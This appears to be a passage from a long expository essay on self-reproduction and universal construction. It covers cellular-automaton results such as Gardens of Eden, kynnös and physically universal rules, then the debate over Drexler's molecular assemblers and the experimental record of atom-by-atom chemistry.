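*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* proposes a definition that would exclude such cases. An object counts as a self-reproducer if it meets four conditions:

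- It produces an unlimited number of copies.
- It divides into a code and a machine, where most random changes to the code reappear in the offspring and most changes to the machine don't.
- The machine can be worked out from the code.
- If someone removes the machine, the code stops multiplying.

The paper proves that no pattern under the modulo-2 rule meets all four, since the code keeps multiplying after the machine is gone. It also excludes a rule under which a live cell infects its neighbours, because the infected cells form one growing blob instead of separate copies.

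The test for code and machine requires intervening on the object, and the paper explains why using two hypothetical systems in which an object consists of a tape and a machine. In one system the offspring's machine is decoded from the tape, and in the other it is copied from the parent's machine. If the parent's machine matches its tape, both systems produce the same family tree, so observing the undisturbed tree cannot distinguish them. The difference appears only when the parent's machine is damaged, because the offspring then comes out intact in the first system and damaged in the second.

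Suppose the rule copies a tape only if the machine beside it matches a secret string of $L$ bits. The rule already contains the string, and the machine only has to match it. A working machine still looks highly specialised, because only one machine in $2^L$ works. An observer who ignored the rule would credit the machine with information that the rule supplies.

The definition does not require an object to build anything other than itself, so it does not test for universality. The paper shows that von Neumann's machine, the main intended example, would meet the definition if a complete implementation satisfied several conditions, such as descendants never colliding, but it only conjectures that such an implementation exists. The paper's declaration on AI use credits Anthropic's Claude with writing the definitions and proofs in this part, and mentions no machine check of the proofs.

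The paper does not state whether Langton's loops qualify. They probably fail the inheritance requirement, because a random change to the circulating signals would usually stop the new loop from closing.

### A constructor for every byte string

Norton's constructor for stored networks is universal only over networks that fit in the memory of a larger network. He proves a separate theorem that he also calls universal construction, in which the products are strings of bytes. The machine is a network of 17,598 threshold units that acts as a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. A program of 21 such instructions reads a recipe from a tape and outputs bytes.

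A recipe is a list of two kinds of item. One kind lists up to 127 bytes, and the other gives one byte and the number of times to repeat it. The recipe stores each of these bytes negated, so that the machine can recover it by subtracting it from zero. Norton proves that the program halts on every recipe and outputs exactly the string it describes. He also proves that every byte string $f$, of length $|f|$, has a recipe of length at most

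$$|f| + \left\lceil \frac{|f|}{127} \right\rceil + 1 .$$

A string of 1,000 bytes thus needs a recipe of at most 1,009 bytes. Together, the two results mean that this one machine can output any finite byte string, given the right tape.

This is a weak kind of universality because the program only unpacks its input. For a string without repetition, the recipe is longer than the string itself. A machine that copied its tape straight to its output would also produce every byte string. The theorem is useful mainly because the strings include complete specifications of machines. The 27-instruction program that outputs a specification of its own machine extends this program. It unpacks the recipe and then outputs the recipe itself, which takes 1,664,939 steps when the recipe describes the program's own network and memory.

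Norton's results for stored networks come closer to what von Neumann meant by construction, because the constructor writes a network into memory and the network then runs. Norton's 143-record constructor has a 3,718-bit body and a 3,150-bit description, whereas the tapes in von Neumann's grid are longer than their machines. The description is shorter than the body because the constructor expands a four-bit code for each common type of unit into eight bits of the finished record.

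The stored version of the one-instruction computer has 36,080 records and can also build any network that fits. In a ring with three sections of memory, one generation takes about 96 billion steps.

Norton's machine-checked proofs cover every permitted size of memory, but any particular memory is finite. Copies accumulate until each section of memory holds one, and then the machine keeps overwriting old copies with new ones. It would therefore fail the requirement of unlimited copies in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*. The machine also never reproduces the larger network that runs everything, because that network's full state can't fit inside the part of its memory that a stored network works with.

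## What a cellular-automaton constructor cannot build

Von Neumann's constructor can fill an empty site with any finite pattern of resting cells. Many patterns that contain signals arise later, when a finished machine runs, but others cannot arise from any machine.

Von Neumann's own rule has a five-cell pattern that no constructor can build. It consists of an ordinary wire carrying a signal and four quiet ordinary wires around it, one on each side, all pointing away from it. If the middle wire were quiet too, the constructor could build the pattern. For the middle wire to carry a signal, a neighbour must have passed it that signal one step earlier, and only a confluent cell or a wire pointing at the middle cell could have done so. Neither can become an outward-pointing wire in a single step, because the rule has to empty the cell first and then rebuild it over several steps. The pattern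 therefore has no possible previous state and can appear only in a grid that starts out containing it.

### Gardens of Eden

The mathematician John Tukey gave the name Garden of Eden to an arrangement of the whole grid that no earlier arrangement leads to. Every Garden of Eden contains an orphan, a finite pattern that has no predecessor whatever the surrounding cells contain. The five-cell pattern is an orphan.

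Edward Moore and John Myhill worked out in the early 1960s which rules have orphans, a result discussed in *The Garden of Eden theorem* (2017). Two arrangements are twins if they differ in only finitely many cells and become identical at the next step, so that the rule loses the information that distinguished them. Moore proved that a rule with twins has orphans, and Myhill proved the converse.

Both proofs count patterns, and the method is easy to see with a simple rule. In a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, a cell will be 1 at the next step exactly when it and its right-hand neighbour are both 1 now. A lone 1 between two 0s disappears, so replacing 010 with 000 never changes the next step.

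A row of 18 cells can be divided into six blocks of three. Each block has eight possible contents, but two of them have the same effect, so the row can have at most $7^6 = 117{,}649$ different effects. The row determines the next state of its first 17 cells, since the last cell also depends on a neighbor outside the row. There are $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ possible rows of 17 cells, so at least 13,423 of them have no predecessor. The counting doesn't identify any of them, but the shortest orphan in this rule is 101. Its two 1s could only come from four 1s in a row, which would produce 111 instead.

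The proof of Myhill's half uses the same two numbers. There are 131,072 rows whose 1s all lie within a given stretch of 17 cells. At the next step, any 1s must lie within a stretch of 18 cells, which divides into six blocks of three. Because 101 is an orphan, none of these blocks can be 101, so there are at most 117,649 possible results. Two of the starting rows must therefore lead to the same result, which makes them twins.

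In two dimensions the numbers are much larger. A five-by-five block of dead cells in the Game of Life has the same effect as one with a single live cell in the middle, since that cell dies and leaves nothing behind. A square of $k \times k$ such blocks determines the next state of a square two cells narrower, so an orphan must exist once

$$(2^{25}-1)^{k^2} < 2^{(5k-2)^2}.$$

This first happens when $k$ is about 465 million, which makes the square about 2.3 billion cells wide. The inequality holds for large enough $k$ because the saving from twins grows with the area of the square, while the loss at the border grows only with its perimeter. Moore and Myhill's theorem can fail on spaces that branch like a tree, where a region's border is about as large as its interior.

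Banks showed in 1971 that Life has Gardens of Eden, and computer searches have since found orphans far smaller than expected from the counting argument. Checking whether a given pattern is an orphan is still laborious. A predecessor of an $n \times n$ pattern covers $(n+2) \times (n+2)$ cells (*Cultivating the Garden of Eden*, 2022), so a ten-by-ten pattern has $2^{144}$ candidate predecessors. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, proved that recognising orphans is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. They also proved that no algorithm can always tell whether an infinite pattern that repeats in both directions has a predecessor.

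Von Neumann's rule has twins, which are different patterns that can be swapped without changing what happens next, because his machines have to erase things. When a special wire erases a quiet ordinary wire, it leaves an empty cell, whichever way the ordinary wire pointed. By Moore's theorem, a rule with twins must also have orphans, which are patterns that no earlier configuration can produce, even if nobody has found one. Orphans do not count against a constructor's universality because the rule makes them impossible to build, just as the laws of physics make perpetual motion machines impossible.

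### Patterns that can last but never begin

A pattern may have a predecessor and still be impossible for a constructor to build. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a Life pattern with a predecessor but no predecessor two steps back. The question stayed open until 2016, when ConwayLife forum member mtve found patterns whose histories go back exactly one, two and three steps. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved that every number of steps is possible. A pattern whose history goes back at most $n$ steps can occur only in the first $n$ steps of a grid's existence, so a constructor that needs more than $n$ steps cannot build it.

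The method starts from a repeating background that fills the grid and has only itself as a predecessor. Changing one cell creates a disturbance that spreads left and right by one column per step and can never disappear. One then runs the grid for $n$ steps and cuts out a large enough patch around the disturbance. The disturbance must shrink at every step backwards in time. After $n$ steps back it is as small as it can be, so one more step back would require it to vanish, which the rule forbids.

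Conway had also asked for a still life (a pattern that never changes) whose only predecessor is itself, ignoring debris that fades away at a distance. Salo and Törmä solved one version of this problem with a repeating pattern they named kynnös. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, to find a predecessor of a patch and then others that differ from it, until they had established which cells are the same in every predecessor. They discarded the cells that could vary and repeated the search until they were left with a patch that must already have been present one step earlier. This patch is a 22-by-28 rectangle with eight cells missing from each corner, and it fits inside a still life with 306 live cells.

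That patch can appear at one step only if it was already there at the step before, so if it is on the grid now, it has been there since the start. Left alone, it stays for ever. A glider can destroy it, and after that nothing can bring it back, not even rewriting every cell outside its position between steps.

Unlike an orphan, which cannot have a past, the kynnös patch can have an infinite past that obeys the rule throughout, but no part of that past is a construction. The proof covers only the patch, and it remains open whether a still life exists in which every live cell is forced in this way. But it was the first proof that some still lifes cannot be built from gliders, and so cannot be built by any constructor in Life.

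### Transforming any region at all

Information also cannot pass through a ring of kynnös at least 22 cells thick without permanently destroying the ring. A machine outside therefore cannot examine or change the contents without destroying the ring. This limits a machine that is supposed to turn whatever it finds into something else, but not a constructor that fills empty sites.

Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asked whether any rule avoids such obstacles. He was interested in what it means to control a physical system when the controller obeys the same laws as the thing it controls. A cellular automaton is physically universal if, for every finite region $R$ and every reversible transformation $\pi$ of its contents, there is some way $e$ of filling the rest of the grid, and some time $t$, such that

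$$\alpha_t(e, c)\big|_R = \pi(c) \quad \text{for every initial content } c \text{ of } R,$$

where $\alpha_t$ means running the rule for $t$ steps. The surroundings thus have to contain a machine that carries out the transformation without anyone telling it in advance what is in the region.

Janzing needed such a strong definition because weaker ones are too easy to meet. For example, if the rule just moves every cell's state one place to the right at each step, one can produce any pattern in any region by placing a copy of it to the left and waiting. But the rule can only shift the region's old contents elsewhere.

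Life fails the test because it has twins. A lone live cell deep inside a region disappears in one step, before anything outside can interact with it. The region then has the same future as an empty one, so no machine can turn the two into different results. The same argument excludes every rule with twins, so a physically universal rule must be reversible, meaning that each arrangement has exactly one predecessor. Schaeffer's *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2014) points out that reversibility is not enough. Norman Margolus had designed a reversible rule in which particles behave like billiard balls and can carry out any computation, but it allows walls that nothing can penetrate, move or destroy. A machine cannot reach what is inside such a wall, and it cannot build one.

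### How Schaeffer's rule works

Schaeffer found a physically universal rule. Each cell either contains a particle or is empty, and the rule updates the grid in two-by-two blocks. If exactly three of a block's four cells contain particles, the block stays as it is. Otherwise each cell swaps contents with the one diagonally opposite. The division into blocks then shifts by one cell diagonally, and the rule applies again. Applying the rule twice to the same block restores it, so the rule is its own inverse.

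A lone particle moves diagonally forever, and two particles pass without affecting each other. When three meet, all three turn back. Every operation in Schaeffer's machines comes from these collisions.

No region can be walled off under this rule, because everything inside it leaves. Schaeffer proved that any arrangement of particles in a $2n \times 2n$ square, with the rest of the grid empty, will leave the square within $2n$ steps. The contents separate into four square groups of $n^2$ cells each, moving northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest. Collisions happen only where the groups still overlap. A block at the edge of the overlap goes straight from four possible particles to two, which are too few to collide.

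The places where particles can come out are therefore known in advance, and the presence or absence of a particle at each place encodes one bit. The surrounding machine consists of more particles, timed to meet these signals and turn them until they all travel northeast in a single column.

The machine then computes with the signals. To calculate whether all of several chosen bits are 0, it sends a particle along the column. The particle turns back if it meets a chosen signal that contains a particle. If it reaches the end, it helps deflect another particle into the column, recording the answer as a new signal. This operation is NOR, and combinations of NOR gates can calculate any function of a fixed number of bits. The machine uses them to work out from the escaped signals what the region originally contained, and then to apply the desired transformation.

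The last calculation determines which particles to send back. Since the rule is its own inverse, four suitable groups will converge on the region and form the required pattern, just as the old contents split into four groups when they left. Schaeffer estimates that a simple transformation of a ten-by-ten square would take about 50,000 steps, and he has run the construction in Golly.

The number of particles on the grid never changes, but this does not restrict what happens in the region, because the surroundings can supply or absorb particles. The fixed number would matter if the machine had to end up in the same state whatever the region had contained. Schaeffer asked whether any rule allows all reversible transformations under that condition. His own probably does not, since its way of turning a signal leaves copies behind. Salo and Törmä's *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular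 Automaton* (2015) gives a physically universal rule on a single row of cells, with 16 states and interactions between cells up to two apart. The later version of the paper adds what they call a reversibly universal automaton. Schaeffer also built a quantum version, in *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (2015).

### What total control costs

In a physically universal cellular automaton, no pattern can be permanently safe from outside interference. Janzing proved this by assuming the opposite, that a finite area can be prepared so that a region inside it keeps a chosen pattern from step $t_0$ onwards, whatever lies outside the area. For any second area of the same shape more than $t_0$ cells away, physical universality guarantees that some arrangement of the remaining cells makes the two areas swap contents. Signals cross at most one cell per step, so the swap finishes after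 $t_0$. The region then holds part of the second area's contents, which can differ from the chosen pattern, and this contradicts the assumption.

The same openness also lets disorder into a region. If a small arrangement of cells can trigger a swap between the region and its neighbour, random surroundings will sometimes contain that arrangement. Transformations that are easier to trigger are therefore harder to protect against. Janzing's bound implies that with two-state cells and a ten-cell trigger, which occurs by chance once in 1,024 cases, a region of 100 cells gains on average at least about 0.1 bits of disorder.

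Any finite machine in Schaeffer's world eventually flies apart into four groups of particles if the rest of the grid is empty. Aaronson, in a blog post also called *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, notes that no finite set of particles there can compute forever. He thinks that one could adapt Schaeffer's construction into a single machine that reads the desired transformation from a string of bits. That machine would still not be a constructor in Deutsch's sense, because it would not retain the ability to repeat the task. Aaronson adds that one stray particle could ruin the construction.

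Conway's Game of Life is the opposite case. It has machines that build copies of themselves, but it also has stable patterns that no machine can build and regions that no machine can read, so neither kind of universality guarantees the other.

### From grids to physics

The kynnös patch shows that the laws of Life allow some objects to exist that no machine could make. The same is true of von Neumann's grid, but not of finite patterns in Schaeffer's world, where suitable surroundings can put any pattern into any region. Whether the real world allows such objects depends on its actual laws, so an object's existence alone doesn't settle whether anything could build it.

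Physicists generally take the known microscopic laws to be reversible, like Schaeffer's rule and unlike Life's. Aaronson says there is almost a consensus that even black holes eventually return the information that falls into them, in a highly scrambled form. If the laws are reversible, nature has no twins, and the argument that Life has Gardens of Eden does not apply to it. But Margolus's walls also exist in a reversible world, so reversibility alone cannot show that a machine could make every permitted object.

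Aaronson does not know whether our universe is physically universal, and he thinks the answer depends on how one defines the term in a world with quantum theory and gravity. Physical universality would require a device that could rearrange matter, and even the geometry of space and time at the smallest scales, in any way the laws allow. A universal constructor would need less power, so one might still exist in a universe with a few objects that nothing could build.

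## Molecular assemblers and the range of things they could make

Von Neumann planned to put chemistry back into his theory once he had settled the logic, but he died in 1957 before doing so. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk about how small machines could become. He started with real atoms and knew of no physical principle that would stop people from arranging them one by one.

Feynman suggested having machines build smaller machines. An operator would work a set of mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, and use them to make quarter-size tools and a still smaller set of hands. Each set would make ten copies of the next, so the number of hands would grow as their size shrank. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2% of the material in one full-size lathe. At every stage the operator would have to improve the precision of the tools, since errors too small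 to matter in a large lathe would ruin a small one.

Feynman thought that a physicist using the smallest machines could make any chemically stable substance whose structure a chemist wrote down, by putting the atoms where the chemist wanted them. He also expected chemists to learn to make everything by their own methods before his machines were ready.

### Drexler's claim and its limits

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that people could build complex structures by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he used the name "assemblers" for devices that would do this. He expected engineers to start with machines made of protein, like those in cells, and use them to build a second generation from tougher materials. In the book's first chapter, which GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) quotes, he claimed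 that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

Drexler qualified this claim in the notes to the same book, *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that assemblers could expand their toolkits by building new tools, but "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His example was a delicate structure that, like a stone arch, falls apart unless all its pieces are already in place. Builders of arches use scaffolding, but a design might leave no room to insert scaffolding or remove it. One of the book's section headings contains the words "universal assembler", but Freitas and Merkle point out that the term does not occur in the text, or anywhere in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

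The kynnös patch in the Game of Life is an extreme case of the same problem, since it can last for ever but no sequence of steps leads to it. Drexler thought few structures of practical interest would be like this, but he had no proof, and nobody has surveyed the possible structures to check.

By 2015 Drexler was making a narrower claim. He told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, and that he had never meant assemblers to be universal in the sense that Turing's machine is. He now preferred to talk about atomically precise manufacturing, meaning the programmable production of large objects with a specified atomic structure. He said this does not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

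Even the narrower claim is very broad. Drexler suggested that such systems could make everything modern industry makes, and more, from molecules containing common elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon. This can't be literally true of copper wire, because rearranging molecules does not create copper. He presumably meant that the systems could make products that do the same jobs, or could use other feedstocks where needed.

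### How a tool would place a molecule

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a solution collide at random and react at their most reactive sites. If a molecule has two similar sites, a chemist who wants to change only one of them has to block the other. In positional chemistry, which Drexler calls mechanosynthesis, a machine selects the site by bringing the reactive molecule to it.

The physicist Richard Jones, a sceptic about Drexler's designs, lists the basic operations in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, a post on his blog. The workpiece starts with a layer of hydrogen atoms that occupy the spare bonds on its surface and make it unreactive. The machine then has to:

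1. remove the hydrogen at the chosen site, which exposes a bond;
2. pick up a building block from a supply;
3. move the block to the site;
4. make the block bond to the site, and let go of it;
5. cover any exposed bonds again, if the next steps require it.

Releasing the block is difficult because it has to bond to the tool before it can bond to the workpiece. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, illustrates one of Drexler's solutions. The tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond, and the atom's free side reacts with a strained double bond in the workpiece without crossing an energy barrier. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond that holds the atom. Pulling away breaks the other half and leaves the carbon behind.

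After the tool deposits its atom, the machine has to reload it, or the tool would work only once, like a stick of dynamite. In Soft Machines' *Debating Radical Nanotechnology*, Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves atoms with scanning probes, calls tip technology the main stumbling block, because even one simple step of mechanosynthesis needs several chemically different tips and a way to regenerate a tip after each use.

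The tool must also hold still enough to hit the right site. Heat makes everything vibrate, and a tool held with stiffness $k$ at temperature $T$ typically strays from its intended position, along any one direction, by

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k}},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tool would be closer to the wrong site less than once in a billion tries. At 1 newton per metre the typical error is 0.064 nanometres, and the tool would be closer to the wrong site about one time in 20.

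Drexler's mature designs use stiff materials such as diamond because a machine must be stiff to position small molecules accurately. He told GiveWell that an early machine made of biological molecules would not be stiff enough to do this. Such a machine could place larger blocks, and what it could make would depend on which blocks chemists could supply.

### What limits the range of products

A positional machine needs a reaction for every kind of bond it makes. For each reaction, a tool must hold the building block firmly enough to carry it, then release it at the site. The same tool will work at another site only if the surrounding atoms are similar enough.

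The number of different surroundings an atom can have grows quickly with the number of elements. If an atom has four neighbours and each can be one of two elements, there are 5 possible combinations, ignoring the neighbours' arrangement and the kinds of bond. With 10 elements there are 715, and with 80 there are about 1.8 million. Most of these would never occur in a stable material, but a designer who wants to build with all the elements still has far more cases to check than one who uses only carbon and hydrogen. Freitas and Merkle restrict their analysis to hydrocarbons for this reason. They roughly count 16 or 24 kinds of surroundings for carbon, which they consider few enough to analyse accurately, even allowing for effects beyond the nearest atoms.

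The unfinished product also has to keep its shape between steps. Atoms at a freshly exposed surface have spare bonds, and on many materials they shift and bond to each other, a process called reconstruction. The site that the design specifies may then no longer exist. Jones argues in the Foresight Institute's *MNT Soft Machines debate continues* that proponents favour hydrogen-covered diamond largely because it does not reconstruct. If so, success with diamond would be weak evidence that most other materials would work. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* he lists this problem first, because the tiny cogs and gears in Drexler's designs are nearly all surface.

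The tool also has to reach the site. It's much larger than the atom it places, so it can't work at the bottom of a narrow hole or inside a closed cavity. A machine can often avoid this problem by building in a different order, or by making two halves and joining them. Joining the halves requires its own reaction that works across the whole seam.

These limits apply whether or not the finished product is stable. A chemist can calculate that a structure would last indefinitely without knowing any sequence of reactions that produces it. The phrase "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist" does not distinguish structures that could exist from those that could be made.

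### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article, Smalley argued that assemblers would need "fingers" to control atoms, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space around a reaction and too sticky to let the atoms go. Drexler answered with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003 with three further letters and an introduction by Baum.

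Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler moves whole molecules, and the atoms within a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing needs to hold each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers too.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes, but he wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't build anything that is chemically unstable in it. Biology can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. An assembler with enzyme-like tools would therefore be limited to something like "the meat and bone of biology", and an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

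Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do what water and catalysts do in solution. Because the machine would keep molecules apart until they are meant to react, it would avoid most side reactions. If a particular combination gave the wrong product, the designer would change the reactants, their positions or the neighbouring groups, or choose a different product.

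In his last letter, Smalley said that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that an arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and products would work reliably.

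Drexler won the argument with Smalley over whether an assembler would need fingers to hold each atom. Smalley's objection would apply equally to a ribosome, which joins amino acids at a chosen place without such fingers. Moriarty, who shares many of Smalley's doubts, agrees with Drexler on this. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reported a 2011 interview in which Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and that Smalley's objections to its physical chemistry were flawed.

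Smalley's argument about water has two weaknesses. Chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents with very little water since the 1980s. The more serious problem is that his argument covers only what a water-based machine makes directly. Human bodies consist of proteins and other products of water-based chemistry, yet humans make steel by building furnaces. An assembler restricted to biological materials could likewise make a wider range of things if it could build tools that work under other conditions. Drexler's plan depends on such a transition, from soft machines in solution to hard machines in a vacuum, but his letters only outline it.

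Drexler's reply on side reactions is right that keeping molecules apart prevents them from meeting in the wrong place. But, as Smalley argued, two molecules that meet in the right place can still react in the wrong way. Drexler's answer was to choose reactants that don't have this problem, and he claimed digital reliability only for "suitably chosen reactants". The two men disagreed about how many suitable choices there are.

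Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled how wide a range of things an assembler could make. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes as well as the products of organic synthesis, and he expected positional control to add to these methods. But even if some process can make a material, a positioning tool may not be able to, and one machine may not be able to make them all. Smalley gave reasons to expect difficulty, but he was wrong to treat Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that none existed.

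Drexler's and Smalley's positions were also closer than their letters suggest. Freitas and Merkle note that Smalley argued against a "completely universal" assembler, which Drexler did not claim, and that Smalley had elsewhere accepted that most interesting structures that are reasonably stable can probably be made one way or another. Jones, a sceptic who had hoped Smalley would deliver a decisive blow to Drexler's ideas, concluded in Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* that he had not.

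### A list that someone wrote down

Freitas and Merkle later produced something close to the list that Smalley had asked for. Their 2008 paper, summarised in *Molecular manufacturing*, describes a minimal set of nine kinds of tool for building diamond, using carbon, hydrogen and germanium. One tool removes a hydrogen atom, another adds one, and a third places a pair of carbon atoms. The other six are handles and auxiliary tools. The paper describes 65 reaction sequences made up of 328 steps, along with several hundred side reactions that could spoil them.

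They calculated that these tools could make diamond surfaces of any size, sheets of graphene, carbon nanotubes and several kinds of carbon chain, and could also make and reload all nine tools from simple gases. The set is therefore closed, meaning that a machine equipped with it would not need tools from elsewhere, although it would still need the gases and something to hold and move the tools.

The list of reactions is not very short, but it is far from universal. It includes none involving oxygen, nitrogen or any metal, so a machine limited to it could not make water, protein or a copper wire, even if it had the necessary atoms. The list limits what the machine can make, as the list of parts limited von Neumann's constructor. Some scenarios about hostile AI, such as the one that *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines, also involve nanomachines made of diamond.

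The whole list rests on quantum-chemical calculations, which predict high reliability at 80 kelvin (about −193 °C) and moderate reliability at room temperature. In an eight-page letter, Moriarty had already criticised an earlier scheme by Freitas for building diamond tools. According to Soft Machines, he questioned how a small diamond cluster would grow and whether the tool's tip would form the required pyramid shape. Calculations on a finished tool do not answer either question.

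### What the reviewers concluded

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering briefly considered assemblers in a 2004 report on nanotechnology, describing a machine that could make any object by picking atoms out of its surroundings and placing them one at a time. They repeated Smalley's objections about fingers and added that surrounding molecules would constantly bombard the machine and ruin its accuracy. They also cited the chemist George Whitesides, who doubted that such a machine could manage the energy that each reaction absorbs or releases. They reported that most scientists believed a mechanical self-replicating nano-robot was impossible.

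GiveWell notes that the report covers the subject in only two pages, and that its sources are the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper co-written by Drexler, and Whitesides's opinion. The report describes the "universal" version of the machine, which Drexler disowned. The point about bombardment applies to a soft device floating in a liquid, but much less to a stiff one in a vacuum. The report is therefore good evidence about scientific opinion in 2004, but rather weak evidence about what a more limited machine could make.

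The US National Academies examined the question more carefully in 2006, at the request of Congress. Their committee did not identify specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but found the ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, or which reactions they would eventually be able to perform, so it took no position on the range of things they could make. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that connect to the theory.

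Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible, since cells are full of them. He argues in a post on Soft Machines that cells are compelling evidence for some radical form of nanotechnology but no evidence for Drexler's rigid version. He told GiveWell that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to rigid ones, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. He has also suggested that rigid nanomachines might work only in a narrow range of environments, such as a vacuum at low temperature. This would limit the materials they could use as well as what they could make, because they could not be released into soil or seawater.

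Moriarty gives Drexler more credit on the chemistry and is more definite about the range of materials. He said in the 2011 interview that experiments had shown that mechanical force alone can drive the chemistry of single atoms. He thought that Drexler had chosen his materials in *Nanosystems* carefully and cleverly, with the surface problems in mind. But he had never understood why proponents claimed that the same schemes would extend to all other materials, or to practically every element in the periodic table. A universal assembler would require that claim to be true, and Drexler no longer made it in his 2015 statement.

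### What experiments have shown

Moriarty insists on separating mechanosynthesis from the wider class of experiments that move single atoms and molecules. In most of these experiments, a sharp metal tip hovers just above a surface in a vacuum. Sometimes the tip drags an atom sideways without making a chemical bond. In many other cases, electrons from the tip break a bond, or the tip only prepares a site for an ordinary chemical reaction. Only some experiments use the position and force of the tip to make the bond, as Drexler's scheme requires.

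| Year | What moved or reacted | Surface | Temperature | What drove the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Xenon atoms | Nickel | 4 K | Weak attraction to the tip | 35 atoms in a chosen pattern |
| 1999 | Carbon monoxide and iron | Silver | 13 K | Voltage and current from the tip | One or two molecules bonded to an iron atom |
| 2000 | Fragments of iodobenzene | Copper | 20 K | Electrons, and dragging by the tip | Single molecules of biphenyl |
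| 2003 | Silicon atoms | Silicon | 78 K | Force alone | Single atoms removed and replaced |
| 2008 | Tin and silicon atoms | Silicon coated with tin | Room temperature | Force alone | Atoms swapped between tip and surface |
| 2016 | Chlorine atoms | Copper | Stable up to 77 K | Current from the tip | A rewritable memory of about 8,000 bits |
| 2020 | A ring of 18 carbon atoms, freed of its bromine | Salt on copper | 5 K | Voltage pulses | 64% yield |
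| 2024 | Arsenic atoms | Silicon | Patterning, then gas and heat | Electrons, then ordinary chemistry | 97% yield |

Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer arranged xenon atoms to spell "IBM", their employer's name. This is the most famous of these results, but it has the least to do with chemistry, because xenon hardly bonds to anything and the pattern survives only in extreme cold. In 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee bonded iron atoms to carbon monoxide molecules. A year later, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a known organic reaction on individual molecules, splitting off iodine, bringing two of the remaining rings together and joining them.

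The silicon and tin experiments, by Japanese groups that included Noriaki Oyabu, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and Oscar Custance, are the clearest early support for Drexler's principle. They show that force can break and make strong bonds at a chosen site, at room temperature in the tin experiment. The range of structures was still limited, because the tip only exchanged atoms that already fit the surface, within a flat layer, and did not build upwards.

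The methods that rely least on the tip are the most reliable. The arsenic experiment, by Taylor Stock and colleagues, uses a method that John Lyding's group developed in the 1990s. The tip removes selected hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface. Arsine gas then reacts only at the bare spots, and the arsenic enters the crystal within four atomic sites of the intended place. The 97% yield is excellent for making electronic devices, but it depends on chemistry that suits arsenic and silicon. Other researchers have done something similar with phosphorus. Each further element needs a gas that reacts at the bare spots and not with the hydrogen.

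Even when each step has a high yield, the overall yield falls quickly as the number of steps grows. At 97% per step, a sequence of 100 placements would succeed completely about 5% of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 almost never, unless the machine can detect and correct its mistakes. In the ring experiment, the tip made one molecule at a time, and about a third of the attempts failed.

In 2025 researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported a way around part of Moriarty's tip problem. The tip is normally the least understood object in such an experiment, because nobody can see which atoms are at its end. The researchers attached designed molecules to a silicon surface and used them to image the tip and react with it, so that these molecules served as the well-defined tool. They repeatedly removed hydrogen atoms from the tip with a molecule that ends in two triple-bonded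 carbon atoms, the same kind of group that Freitas and Merkle's toolset uses to remove hydrogen. They expected the method to extend to other elements, but they demonstrated only one of the many operations that building an object would take.

### Programmable machines in solution

Chemists have also built programmable molecular machines, each of which can make only a few products. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group made an assembly line from DNA, in which a walking DNA structure passes three stations. Each station can be set to deliver a particle or keep it, so the line can make $2^3 = 8$ different products. In 2017 David Leigh's group made a molecule that moves a reactant between two sites, each of which favours a different spatial arrangement of the product. The order of the moves determines which of four products the molecule makes. All four contain the same atoms bonded in the same sequence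 but differ in shape.

An earlier machine from Leigh's group, published in 2013, is more like a ribosome. A ring travels along a molecular track, picking up three amino acids and joining them into a chain in the order they sit on the track. The process takes about 36 hours, though some $10^{18}$ copies work at once. The ring strips the track as it goes, so each machine works only once and isn't a constructor by Deutsch's definition. A ribosome can use the same RNA many times, and even short RNAs can encode more products than all of these machines can make.

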